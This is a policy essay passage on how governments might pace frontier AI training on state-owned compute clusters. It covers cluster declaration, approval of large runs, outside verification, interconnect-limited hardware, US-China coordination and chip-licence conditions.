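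### Pacing frontier AI on state-owned machines

In late 2026, proposals emerged to pace frontier AI by controlling how quickly developers move to more powerful models. Sastry and colleagues had listed the pace of progress among the things governments could influence through compute, for instance by changing how fast supply grows. They also listed tools that apply to individual clusters, such as limits on connections between chips and systems that require several parties to approve a large training run.

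Any such scheme would have to cover state-owned clusters or explain why it did not. If it exempted them, a four-month pause at private labs would be long enough for JUPITER to complete a run of 10²⁶ operations. A government that wanted to catch up would be tempted to do exactly that, and private developers would have a reason to seek partnerships with public clusters. Including them would mean that each government:

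- declared every cluster above an agreed size, including those it would rather keep secret
- required users to get approval before a training run above the threshold
- stopped its own flagship projects when the rules required it
- let someone outside the government check that it had done so

The first two would be easy for civilian programmes, which already publish their chip counts and approve each project. Stopping a run would also disrupt a shared research machine less than a private lab, because other scientists are usually waiting to use the chips for work such as weather models or physics simulations. A cluster that a government built mainly to train a national AI model would have less other work to run during the pause.

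Outside verification is much harder for governments to accept. If a training run needed approval from two governments, each could block the other's runs. That is close to the foreign dependence that sovereign programmes are supposed to reduce, and a government might reasonably fear that a rival would use its veto for commercial advantage. An international body that only counted computing operations, with no power over what users train, would be easier to agree on but a weaker check.

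Hardware limits avoid some of this difficulty. A government could buy a cluster whose chips have fast connections within groups of 64 and slow ones between groups. It would work well for start-ups and for running existing models but would train a very large model slowly. Inspectors could verify the design once instead of monitoring every job. This design makes most sense for new clusters that serve many small users. It would not suit JUPITER, because large scientific simulations also need fast connections across the whole machine. Sastry and colleagues caution that some of their proposed tools still need basic research.

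The United States and China matter most, since together they have nearly all the computing power for frontier AI. VOA reports that before a November summit, the US Treasury secretary said the two sides would work out ways to warn each other of AI safety problems and share methods for testing advanced systems. Officials had discussed an emergency notification mechanism in September, but it was not yet working. An agreement on pacing would need much more, including some way to count the compute that Chinese state-owned companies run.

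Other countries' public clusters could join later, and the United States could use chip licences to press them to join. For example, a licence for 20,000 new chips might require the buyer to report large training runs. That would probably work for a few years, because most governments have no other supplier. But it would also confirm their fear that Washington can use chips to dictate how they use their own machines, and strengthen the case for buying from Huawei or funding an alternative.
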